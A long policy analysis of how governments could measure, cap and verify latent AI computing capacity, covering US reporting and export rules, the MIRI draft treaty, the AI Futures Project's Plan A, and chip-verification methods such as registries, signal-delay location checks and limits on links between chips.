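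The department thought that at most 15 companies, and possibly none, exceeded the thresholds. It estimated that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, a small burden for companies of that size. Heim and Koessler think a crude measure can justify light duties of this kind.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to collect information about whether US industry can supply the country's defence. The department wanted to know which companies had "the computing hardware necessary to develop" dual-use models so it could ensure defence suppliers had access to them. It would have kept the answers confidential. The draft applied to US companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States, so the government would not have learned about a Chinese company's cluster in China.

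In January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models. President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the draft rule became final. Regular reporting of clusters never began, so there is no evidence of how completely companies would have reported.

The order also directed the department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train a large model. Foreign resellers of the providers' services would have to pass on the same information. Only a training run would have triggered a report, so a foreign customer could have rented an enormous cluster to serve a chatbot without being reported, and then started training on it later.

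The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. The purpose is environmental, but the reports could also help a regulator find large sites. They would not show how many of the chips are suitable for training.

### Chip exports

US export controls apply when someone sends a chip abroad or transfers it once it is there. By late 2026, suppliers needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

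A licence requirement can slow the growth of a foreign company's chip fleet, depending on how freely the government grants licences. It does not affect chips the company already has, and it does little to restrict chips from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

The United States came closest to capping other countries' capacity with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule put most of the world in a second tier, where countries could import chips only up to a cap. The cap could rise if providers met security standards and strict reporting rules, or if the country's government reached an understanding with Washington. A third tier, which included China and Russia, could import no advanced chips at all. Data centre operators could apply for approval as trusted users. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim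 Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, companies without that status would need ordinary licences and would have to include a purchase order or contract showing the actual quantity in their applications. The US government would have learned how large a fleet each applicant was planning.

This was roughly the bargain Belfield proposes, with the United States in place of an international agency. But the caps applied only to imports, so a second-tier country that made its own chips could have exceeded them lawfully, though very few countries can make such chips.

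The Trump administration never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced this in May 2025, it grouped the rule with Biden policies it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a policy statement from the same day warning suppliers that existing "catch-all" controls could apply to chips used for training AI models. Catch-all controls depend on what the supplier knows about the customer's plans, so they are weak against latent capacity, because a customer may have no plans that would trigger them when it buys the chips.

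The administration withdrew its draft replacement rule in March 2026. The draft tied licences to the buyer's planned computing capacity and treated shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips as relatively modest, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Freifeld (2026) quoted a former official who thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration over how to lead in AI and protect national security. People who had seen the draft told her it also seemed burdensome, the administration's own complaint about the Biden rule.

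### Rented chips

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. US authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

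On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict such rentals, and it took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies with headquarters in China or another restricted country. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000, so the threshold is:

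12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

This is less than a hundredth of the 2023 order's threshold for clusters. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore applies long before a customer has rented enough chips for a frontier run, which leaves a wide margin in case customers understate their use. Customers below the threshold could still do a good deal of extra training on a downloaded model, since 750 H100s could perform nearly 8 × 10²³ FLOP in a month.

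A customer might try to avoid the rule by renting a few hundred chips from each of many data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that sites count together if they share resources, balance workloads or copy data between them as a single system. Training one large model across many sites would require connecting them closely, so they might then count together. Unconnected sites would be more useful for inference, including the many attempts that reinforcement learning requires.

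The licence requirement also covers customers that train or provide models for a restricted company, which makes it harder for that company to use an intermediary. If a data centre will not give enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This puts more pressure on data centres than the catch-all controls do, because a supplier no longer benefits from not asking about those customers.

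It has much less control over existing capacity. Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The stated penalty for continuing without one is "future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less so if it already has all the chips it needs. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would extend export law to remote access and would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location.

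The rule exempts computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", the software that chooses what users of a shop or social network see, if the companies submit certain information. The exemption is reasonable as a judgement about current use, but the same chips can also train a language model. A large Chinese platform could lawfully rent far more than 750 H100s abroad and have them ready for a training run, although starting one would break the rule. Legal 500 reports that the details of the exemption are still unclear.

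The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where chips need a licence, because the department thinks diversion is more likely there. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they report monthly. Another provision requires chip factories outside the United States to get a licence before exporting certain chips for designers the US government has not approved. This addresses another way companies can gain capacity, by designing their own chips and paying a foreign factory to make them.

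The US government will decide case by case on applications from data centres that serve restricted companies, and has not yet explained what would count in their favour. It presumes approval for most transfers to the United Arab Emirates, which has its own kind of export agreement with the US. The same law could therefore let foreign capacity grow quickly or hardly at all, depending on how the government uses its discretion.

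Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia follows through, it will have a reporting rule based on capacity, which the United States has not had since January 2025.

### Regulating the company

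A law could also apply to a company because of its size or spending. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This is sample wording, and Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept a different sum or a trigger based on compute spending alone. Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after writing the paper but before it was published.

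Like Caputo, they criticize run thresholds mainly because they think training compute is a poor proxy for what a model can do and how dangerous it is. They point to OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that probably took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train but matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out.

Training compute is also becoming hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the computation that produced synthetic data, or to count part of a run twice if it failed and had to restart. If a model keeps learning after its release, all its ordinary use might count as training. A large model might also produce a more efficient design for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the same rules should apply to the smaller one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could answer each of these questions, but different states would answer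 them differently and developers would exploit the answers.

They also reject a trigger based on dangerous capabilities. If a developer came under regulation by discovering that its model was dangerous, it would have a reason not to test for those capabilities.

Regulating the company avoids these definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes more sense to regulate drugs one by one. A company-wide rule could also cover how a developer protects secret training methods and whether it screens staff for saboteurs, which rules about individual models tend to miss. The duties could range from regular disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations undergo, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't endorse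 a specific set.

The main advantage of a research-spending trigger for regulating latent capacity is that a company would stay covered during a pause. OpenAI would have stayed covered through its halt in September because it spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. But a developer that ended all its research at the end of 2026 would stay covered only through 2027, even if it still had every chip. A cloud company that rented out 300,000 H100e and did no AI research would never be covered. A trigger based on all compute spending, including inference, would close both gaps and would in effect be a capacity threshold in dollars.

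The $1 billion figure is also fairly high. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $1 billion pays for 500 million hours, or about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. This is more than the largest training run of known size. Most developers would cross the threshold before training a model that large, because experiments and salaries count too, but one that copied other companies' methods and skipped most of the experiments might not. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a FLOP threshold because companies change more slowly than models. The group of leading companies probably does change slowly, but the same money buys a more capable model every year, so the dollar figure would also need to fall to cover the same level of danger.

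They consider two objections themselves. The first is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one, for example in banking and labour law, and that with so few companies at the frontier, any such trick would be obvious. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well below the threshold. They admit they have no very good answer to this, and doubt that strict controls on possessing powerful models would work without international cooperation. They suggest investing heavily in making infrastructure more resilient to attack.

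Ball and Ramakrishnan claim that a high spending trigger protects start-ups, but CSET points out that a high training-compute threshold does too, because the largest runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Heim and Koessler value training compute partly because outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. Figures for research spending come from the company's own accounts, and someone has to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research.

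The two approaches can be combined. SB 53 partly does this, since training a large model brings a developer under the law and the developer's revenue then determines how much it has to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a mixed design could be a sensible intermediate step. An article in Lawfare proposes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers, subject to appeal to a government agency and then the courts. It reports that the US executive branch is considering one. Critics worry that the industry would capture such an organisation, or that its rules would be stifling.

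Company rules depend on a government's power over the companies in its territory. They would be of little use against a foreign state's own project, which might publish no accounts and would not be subject to another country's courts.

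## What limits on capacity have been proposed?

National laws do little to constrain a foreign state's own project, so the most detailed proposals for limiting latent capacity are agreements between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues drafted one for MIRI in November 2025, and the AI Futures Project described another, Plan A, in July 2026. Both would require each country to keep nearly all its AI chips where the other could inspect them. The MIRI draft would then stop frontier training, possibly for decades. Plan A would let training continue under a ceiling on capabilities that the two governments would raise together.

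### The MIRI draft

The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would see the code and data and check the methods against an approved list. For models that existed before the treaty, it would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP. Anyone can already download many of these models, so governments can't stop people from running them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications.

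The main proposed limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above it by mid-2025. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies a cautious figure on the grounds that nobody knows how many FLOP would be dangerous. The low limit also leaves a margin for better algorithms. But if the operations needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under six years, so a ban meant to last decades also needs the draft agreement's restrictions on research.

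A separate rule would require any set of chips with a combined speed above that of 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Chips would count as one set if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits a second between machines, or work together on a task. The rule would also cover any set with more memory than 16 H100s, even if it is slower. By comparison, the 2023 US order applied to clusters of about 100,000 H100s.

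Governments would have 120 days to find and list these chips and gather them in monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Governments would then update the list every 90 days and give at least 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them.

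An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. The head of its technical body could change the thresholds alone in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. In a deadlock, either country could block the other's monitored training runs, but also any tightening of the thresholds, which the treaty would need if algorithms kept improving.

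The draft does not cap the total number of chips, so it resembles ordinary nuclear safeguards more than the limits on Iran's centrifuges. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could leave breakout times too short. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments decommissioned the chips and the factories instead. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing models.

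Leaving the treaty would be harder than leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only three months' notice. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the other members made sure it did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. It is hard to see who could make the United States or China comply.

### How much 16 chips could do

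At 50 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or 8 × 10¹⁵, operations a second, so they would need 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues give two years because they assume 8-bit precision, which doubles the speed. Their figure is the better one for the draft as written, since the draft counts 8-bit operations in full.

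| Size of run | 16 H100s, 16-bit | 16 H100s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 14 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (limit for further training of older models) | 145 days | 72 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for new models) | 4 years | 2 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest run of known size) | about 2,000 years | about 1,000 years |

The cluster limit protects the ban on new models much better than the ban on further training. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could break the ban on further training in about ten weeks, although reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation would take about a year. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100 equivalents, which would double these times.

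One reader of the proposal thought a limit of 16 chips was too low. The reader argued that runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP had not caused a catastrophe, and that 16 chips would take nearly 2,000 years to complete one. The reader suggested 64 chips, which would need about 50 years to reach the frontier even after a tenfold improvement in algorithms. The MIRI team replied that most of the disagreement came from the training limit, since they wanted to keep unmonitored runs below 10²⁴ FLOP, not 5 × 10²⁶. They also recommended assuming 8-bit precision in the calculation, in which case 64 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. The reader's allowance for better algorithms also looks small, because a threefold annual improvement would reach tenfold in about two years.

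A commenter on MIRI's post about the thresholds considers it possible to build superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take about 27 hours on a single H100. The commenter argues that no government could enforce a limit that low, and wants a plan that doesn't depend on one. Enforcement also influenced the choice of 16 chips as a threshold. Scher and colleagues think that finding 100,000 chips in one place is easy and finding 10,000 probably is too, but that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

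Experts also disagree on the thresholds for training runs. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked participants about 98 statements and found them divided over what role training compute should play. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose.

### Plan A

In Plan A, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation and not a forecast, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The supply of computing power would at first grow faster than it does now, although Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the advice as "slow everything down". According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's stock would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, compared with 2.6-fold in 2026. Growth would then slow, but by 2040 the stock would still be about 10,000 times its 2030 level.

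Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains its main steps in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and each would send auditors to check. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. Nearly all chips would then go to licensed sites, where monitoring equipment would let each government see what the other's chips were doing. This equipment is unfinished, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop.

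Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would continue to train and sell models from these sites. The two governments would raise the ceiling on capabilities at the same rate and stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Companies and researchers would then use those models to work on making superintelligence safe. Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check the results, without a single global regulator.

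The plan allows some AI progress on the grounds that a long halt probably would not last. Alexander gives the example of the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which Russia and the United States suspended in practice in 2023 and which expired in 2026. A long pause would also give a covert project more time, and cheaper training would eventually put dangerous models within reach of ordinary laboratories. Forethought would rather hold back hardware first and let software improve slowly.

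The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the United States has about 35 million H100e, the missing 1.5 per cent would be about 525,000. Gathered in one place and running at 50 per cent utilisation, they could repeat the largest training run of known size in about three weeks. Chinese companies held 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, and 1.5 per cent of that would be about 17,000, which would take nearly two years to complete the same run. Finding 98.5 per cent of each country's chips would therefore reassure the United States much more than China.

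Hidden chips would probably be scattered, and the Plan A team estimates that a covert project using them would need more than a decade to develop AI that could rapidly improve itself. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

### Dismantling the supply chain or sharing it

A reader who responded to the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that governments willing to accept Plan A could go further by destroying many of the existing chips, along with the most advanced factories and their equipment, and by dispersing the engineers. The reader estimated that if the agreement later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced models again. Governments can also control factories more easily than research, because a new factory is much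 easier to spot than a new algorithm.

One of the plan's authors replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but worried about covert projects. A hidden fleet of 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has far more, but could be decisive once the others had destroyed theirs. The reader thought spies would probably discover such a project, and that most of its chips would wear out after about five years with no replacements. Both positions are guesses. A milder variant would keep the factories but heavily restrict the supply of chips. Another commenter guessed that this alone could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

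Governments could also pool their frontier computing power in one international body. Scher and colleagues list a joint global project as one alternative to their treaty, citing Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's Multinational AGI Consortium (2023) and Miles Brundage's "CERN for AI" (2024). The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. This would leave inspectors with fewer places to watch and give members less reason to race one another.

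Pooling chips at one site concentrates latent capacity instead of reducing it. Like the national project that Berg and Ho imagined, it would allow a much larger training run without any new chips. If the host country seized the site, it would have a fleet of chips that no member could have assembled alone. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending the ban they propose, after researchers have made much more progress on safety.

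*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, proposes a much less powerful agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would receive reports on AI computation from whoever controls the hardware. Countries that refused to join would lose access to high-end chips, much as in Belfield's scheme.

### What a limit could count

A capacity threshold has to limit either uninspected chips or the total computing capacity a country could use for forbidden training if it expelled inspectors. The MIRI draft's cluster limit applies to uninspected chips. It doesn't limit the size of the monitored fleet, and it becomes less useful as algorithms improve. According to a 2026 study, spreading training over many small sites could also weaken limits on cluster size.

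A cap on each country's total stock of chips would limit the size of a breakout after inspectors leave. But a country could still enlarge its biggest cluster by rearranging the chips it has, and the cap might not count chips that its companies rent abroad. Agreeing on the level would also be difficult. Because the United States has most of the world's chips, an equal cap for everyone would mostly cut American capacity. China would have little reason to accept a cap in proportion to current stocks, which would preserve the American lead. By Forethought's figures, Plan A would reduce the US share of computing power from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, and raise China's from 8 to 20 per cent.

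Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that the US AI Diffusion Rule would have required the largest US cloud companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, in addition to the caps on exports. A company could have met that requirement by building more domestically, so it restricted where capacity grew but not the total amount.

A limit on yearly additions might be easier to negotiate because nobody would have to give up chips, but the stock would keep growing. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world added about 30 million H100e in 2026, bringing the stock to about 50 million. If governments held additions to 30 million a year, the stock would still grow by 60 per cent in 2027, to 80 million, compared with 130 million if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

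One advantage of limiting factory output is that very few factories can make advanced chips. Such limits would not affect chips already in use, and a limit on the number of chips would gradually allow more computing power as each chip became faster. Negotiators would also have to decide which chips count. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced ones, and the same factories also make chips for phones and ordinary computers. Their draft avoids some of this difficulty by measuring computing speed, but it still needs a detailed definition to decide which factories to monitor.

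Finally, a treaty could limit the speed of the links between chips. MIRI's summary says the treaty's technical body could do this at monitored facilities. Slower links would hamper pretraining far more than many ordinary services, so this would interfere less with customers than taking chips away. It would do less to restrict reinforcement learning, and it would make the largest models harder to serve. An owner might also put the fast links back, as Iran could have reinstalled its stored centrifuges.

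### Ordinary users and the bill

Neither the MIRI draft nor Plan A would take away today's chatbots. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing models, and developers could get exemptions for training in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. The greatest loss to users would be that general-purpose models would stop improving. The limit of 16 H100 chips would affect few hobbyists, since that many cost about $500,000 in 2025. But MIRI says a well-funded university laboratory might have a cluster of that size, so some academics would have to move their chips into a monitored facility. A facility would have to close if its operators could not show what its chips were doing, which could interrupt harmless services.

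Plan A promises users much better models but could leave them with less privacy. 1a3orn, a pseudonymous blogger, points out in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the inspection equipment would give governments physical access to readable copies of people's exchanges with AI systems. Consumer services that keep no records could use at most 100,000 H100e worldwide, about 0.2 per cent of the stock at the end of 2026. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid the monitoring by running one at home. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work without that ban and with much more private computing. If so, the two governments could prevent the worst loss of privacy, but both would have to choose to do so.

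The inspection equipment itself would be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. The Carnegie Endowment expects America's biggest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in one year. At those rates, inspection would add between $0.7 billion and $7 billion, some of which companies would probably pass on to customers.

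Lost investment would cost much more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would hurt industry and financial markets. They suggest that the US government could take private chips by eminent domain if necessary, which would require it to pay the owners. The members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would fund the treaty's regular budget. The reader who proposed dismantling the supply chain expected this to cause a huge stock market crash, and guessed that merely announcing Plan A would cause one 30 to 50 per cent as large.

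Plan A projects a large net gain for the public. In its scenario, AI produces so much growth that the US government can pay every citizen $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Those payments assume annual economic growth that reaches 100% or more, far beyond anything a modern economy has achieved, so they are a weak reason to accept the plan's more certain drawbacks.

### Objections to a deal between two rivals

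Plan A has no formal procedure for settling disagreements, which 1a3orn considers its biggest problem. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, US regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until China gives way. 1a3orn argues that governments sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes this way, and that they would be especially reluctant to do so under Plan A. The plan would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could reach and destroy the other's chips if the other cheated.

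One of Plan A's authors replied that inspection without a fixed procedure would still be better than what exists now, and invited suggestions. The MIRI draft has a procedure, but its task is much easier because the draft proposes a ban. Under a ban, the two governments can disagree for years without anyone training a larger model, whereas Plan A requires them to keep agreeing on how far to raise the ceiling.

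It is also uncertain whether China would want a deal. The plan predicts that China would join because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. 1a3orn doubts that Chinese leaders see themselves as losing, since US models are only about eight months ahead and China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. The reply to 1a3orn was that whichever country is behind has more reason to sign, so a stronger China would make the United States keener. That is true, but both countries must want a deal at the same time.

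Forethought worries that public algorithms and a larger share of the world's chips would put China in a much better position if the deal collapsed, and that a Chinese victory could end in a global dictatorship. It still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI taking over by more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

American politics would also be an obstacle. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats the agreement as something the president could simply impose. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and the courts would hear claims about property and constitutional rights. The MIRI draft would face the same difficulties, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

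### What governments have taken up

Governments have adopted parts of these proposals, but mostly to control other countries' access to chips. The US rule of November 2026 limits how much computing power foreign data centres can provide to Chinese companies, and Malaysia has said it will make data centres disclose their chip imports. Neither measure limits the chips of the country that adopted it.

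The United States and China have begun to discuss AI. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to a September Reuters report. *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, in The Express Tribune, reported that Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Washington said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it.

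MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty starts with steps of this size. It suggests that the two countries first promise not to use AI for attacks such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking the AI hardware within their borders. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about their most powerful systems and the hardware behind them, and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to check them only after that. The incident channel resembles part of this plan's second stage, but the measures announced in September did not include an exchange of chip counts or advance notice of training runs.

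## Can chips be counted and their use checked?

These limits would be worth little to the United States or China unless each could check the other's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides that task into parts, adapting a scheme the IAEA uses for nuclear material. Companies and governments first declare their large clusters and what they use them for. Inspectors then have to confirm that the declared uses are true, that the declared clusters have no hidden uses, and that no undeclared clusters exist. They may also have to check whether accurately declared work complies with the rules, for example by running safety tests on a model.

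A government that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations and 95 per cent of hidden uses, but only 30 per cent of undeclared clusters. A careful cheat would build an undeclared cluster, so inspectors would have about a 30 per cent chance of catching it, and spending more on the other two checks would not raise that chance.

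Baker and colleagues deal only with large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. At 40 per cent utilisation, 5,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. Their methods therefore suit a rule like the EU's, which has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, much better than they suit the MIRI draft, which bans new models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Following chips from the factory

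New chips are easiest to count at the factory. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that Taiwan's TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors. Most AI chips use a generation of TSMC's technology that probably only two or three plants support. Inspectors could install cameras, count components at each stage of production and make sure the factory disposed of defective parts. They would need the same access to China's chip industry, which is smaller but growing.

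A registry would record each chip's owner and location until the end of its life. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of visiting every chip. If 1 per cent of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A sample of about 3,000 would be equally likely to detect a shortfall of 0.1 per cent, which is 50,000 chips in a registry of 50 million. However, a missing chip may have been broken or mislaid rather than diverted, and sampling cannot detect chips that never entered the registry.

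Comparing import records with a count of the chips at a company's sites can reveal a gap, but investigators still have to explain it. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

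Chips sold before an agreement are harder to trace, because inspectors would have to reconstruct their history from sales records. But most are in conspicuous places. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, believes about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

### Locating chips from a distance

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check a chip's location remotely. Trusted servers around the world send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. Several servers together can narrow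 the location to a general area. That may be enough to show that the chip is in the right country, while revealing little else about its owner.

The chip proves its identity by signing each reply with a secret key stored inside it. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected the method to need new chips, or an extra processor beside each existing one, and probably better protection against tampering. Bills before Congress would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location, but a requirement for new chips would not cover the millions already in use.

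### Finding undeclared data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. Baker and colleagues still treat satellite images, including infrared ones, only as a supplement, because a determined government could evade them. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings. They worry that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, and each site would be much harder to spot than one big site.

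Inspectors could start visiting declared sites immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips and install cameras to show whether any were removed. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants during construction to make sure there are no hidden rooms, and inspectors could do the same for data centres. But they can visit only the sites they know about or suspect.

People who work on a covert project may reveal it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff and the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, which the MIRI draft also includes, as well as rewards and regular meetings between inspectors and employees. Employees could also see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that they would recognise a false one. Interviews might draw information from people who had not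 intended to inform, and intelligence agencies could look for evidence without the other government's cooperation. These measures could begin soon and cheaply, but their effectiveness is uncertain because a government might rely on a small, loyal and closely watched group.

| Method | Maturity | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production records and factory inspections | Feasible with existing methods | Low, since there are few factories | Misses chips sold earlier |
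| Registry with sampled checks | Feasible if governments grant access | Moderate, for records and visits | Misses chips that were never registered |
| Location by signal delay | Needs secure hardware | Low per check, higher if chips need new parts | A stolen key defeats it |
| Power and satellite data | Available now | Low | Misses small or well-hidden sites |
| Inspections and cameras | Could start immediately | Mostly staff, plus the political cost of access | Covers only known or suspected sites |
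| Whistleblowers and interviews | Long used in other fields | Low | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

The cost ratings are rough, because nobody has run any of these methods globally. Most of the weaknesses concern older or hidden chips, so the methods would work best if governments introduced them before the stock of chips grew much larger.

### Telling training from inference

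The simplest way to prove that a chip is not training a model is to switch it off and let inspectors confirm that it has no power. MIRI mentions this as one end of a range of options. Switching the chip off makes it useless, but the options that let it keep working are harder to build.

Inspectors could use patterns in electricity use to tell pretraining from inference. During pretraining, thousands of chips repeat the same steps together, whereas the load from inference rises and falls with customers' demand. Checking these patterns might be enough if the operator is honest. Scher and Thiergart think such measurements would be hard to rely on if a government were trying to deceive the inspectors, though it would help if inspectors could see the code for a while and learn what each kind of work looks like on that site's chips.

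They consider slower links between chips, which the MIRI draft would allow, more promising. For example, a data centre could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still serve a chatbot, because text takes up little data. Suppose each group's outside link were limited to 10 megabytes a second. Training a trillion-parameter model across many groups in the usual way would require each group to share an update for every parameter. At two bytes per parameter, each full update would be two terabytes. Sending it would take 2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 200,000 seconds, or more than two days, and a training run needs many thousands of such updates.

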